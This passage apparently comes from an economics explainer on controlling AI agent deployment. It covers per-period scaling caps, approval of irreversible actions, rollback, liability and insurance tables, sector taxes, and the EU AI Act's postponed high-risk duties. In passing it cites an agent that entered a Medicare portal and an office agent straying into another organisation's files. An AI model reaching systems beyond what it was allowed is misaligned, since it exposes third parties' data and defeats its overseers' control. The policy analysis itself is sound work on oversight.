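Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study how a regulator should control a firm that gives the harm from its technology less weight than society does. The firm chooses how far to scale up the technology and can never scale it back. Both sides learn from use and from the passage of time, and the firm knows at least as much as the regulator. The best policy is to cap how far the firm can scale up in each period and to revise the cap as evidence arrives. This gives society the best guaranteed result, whatever the firm knows and however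 much harm it ignores.

The regulator need not worry about a firm that stays below the cap. The firm is more willing than society to take risks, so any news bad enough to make it hold back would make society want to hold back too. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, of the policies with this guarantee, only the cap is one that a regulator would always want to keep later. Their results also hold when people learn to fix a technology's dangers over time, which gives a second reason to go slowly.

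The regulator must be able to measure how widely a firm uses a technology and enforce the cap, which is hard when any firm can rent an AI model over the internet. The economic model also treats all scaling up as irreversible. A cap on using AI for contract summaries, which a firm can stop at any time, would delay benefits and prevent little harm.

### Approving some actions and reversing others

Human approval takes much less time if a firm requires it only for actions that nobody can undo. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions a year, 2% of them irreversible, and a person needs two minutes to check each action. Checking every action would take more than 3,300 hours, while checking only the irreversible ones would take about 67. Among the successful deployments described earlier, productivity also rose more where people reviewed only exceptions.

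A firm may still not find checking worthwhile. If a checker earns $30 an hour, a two-minute check costs $1. Suppose one irreversible action in 200 is wrong, each mistake does $1,000 of harm, and the checker catches 80% of mistakes. A check then prevents $4 of harm on average. But a firm that pays for only a tenth of the harm would save 40 cents by spending $1, so it skips the check.

Somebody must also decide in advance which actions count as irreversible. Opening a file looks harmless, so an agent like the one that entered the Medicare portal might not have asked for approval. Limiting which systems an agent can reach would better prevent that kind of harm, but it would also make the agent less useful.

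Rollback, or returning a system or its records to an earlier state, works best for changes inside the firm. The firm needs backups, a log of every action, and the old procedure kept ready to use. It can also make some actions reversible by delaying them, for example by holding large payments for a day. Firms have their own reasons to pay for rollback because corrupted records hurt them too, but rollback does not help a customer whose data has leaked.

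Measures that reduce damage also affect how much society should experiment. Gans finds that when adoption is reversible and use reveals the harm, less severe harm makes each mistake less damaging but also makes learning about the harm less valuable, so society has less reason to adopt quickly in order to learn.

### Making the firm pay

Liability law can restore the safety margin, because a firm that expects to compensate people counts the harm among its costs. In the renter's example, suppose the harm of 40 occurs when the firm deploys the system, so any compensation is a sunk cost. The table shows how a renter would respond in Dixit's model.

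| Share of the harm the firm expects to pay | Value at which the firm deploys | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | −30 |
| 10% | 142 | 2 |
| 50% | 195 | 55 |
| 100% | 246 | 106 |

Even a small chance of having to pay for harm makes a firm much more cautious, for the same reason that a small set-up cost does. If courts made the firm pay for a tenth of the harm, society would break even. If they made it pay for half, a firm renting the system would be almost as cautious as one buying it. Liability also doesn't discourage firms from deploying harmless systems, whereas the purchase price of a machine did. A firm liable for all the harm would use the same threshold that society would choose if it rented the system and bore the harm.

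Liability works only if injured people know what happened, can show which firm caused it, and can collect the money. A firm with few assets may expect to go bankrupt before it pays. Liability can also deter useful work. Gans cites research by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, who found that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability.

Insurance would spread the cost and let small firms accept liability they could not otherwise afford, but it can also make them less cautious. Suppose an insurer covers the whole harm for 1.6 a year, which is the interest on 40, and the firm can stop paying when it stops using the system. The firm would then deploy at about 152 instead of 246, still leaving a positive margin of 12. The insurer would lose money on every firm that quit early, so it would have reason to insist on a minimum term, which brings back some of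 the sunk cost, or to require controls such as logs and human approval.

A tax is an alternative when injured people cannot easily sue. Acemoglu and Lensman calculate the yearly tax that would make firms adopt at the right time. In their slower case, a sector whose h is 4 but whose firms act as if it were 2 should pay about 19% of its output in year 30. The tax has to differ between sectors, because a uniform one delays them all without changing which go first. If the government cannot set separate taxes, it can still bar the most dangerous sectors from adopting until the risk has fallen. In either case, it needs a rough idea of where the harm would be greatest.

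### Europe's high-risk rules

The European Union's AI Act sorts systems by intended use and places the heaviest duties on those it classes as high-risk, such as systems that screen job applicants or run critical infrastructure. Providers of these systems must assess risks, keep technical documentation and design the systems so that people can oversee them. They must also report serious incidents, in most cases within 15 days, and these reports would supply some of the information needed to learn from use.

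Much of the cost of complying with the duties is sunk, so they should also make firms more cautious, as a set-up cost does. The Act's article on human oversight requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a stop button or something similar, but a stop button cannot reverse what the system has already done. Because the high-risk classification depends on intended use, an ordinary office agent that strays into another organisation's files may fall outside these duties.

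Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported the new dates in July 2026. The delay gives firms and regulators more time to prepare, but until the new dates renters can deploy high-risk systems without these duties. The Act also largely exempts systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A firm that expects high compliance costs therefore has a reason to deploy before the deadline, even if it would otherwise have waited.
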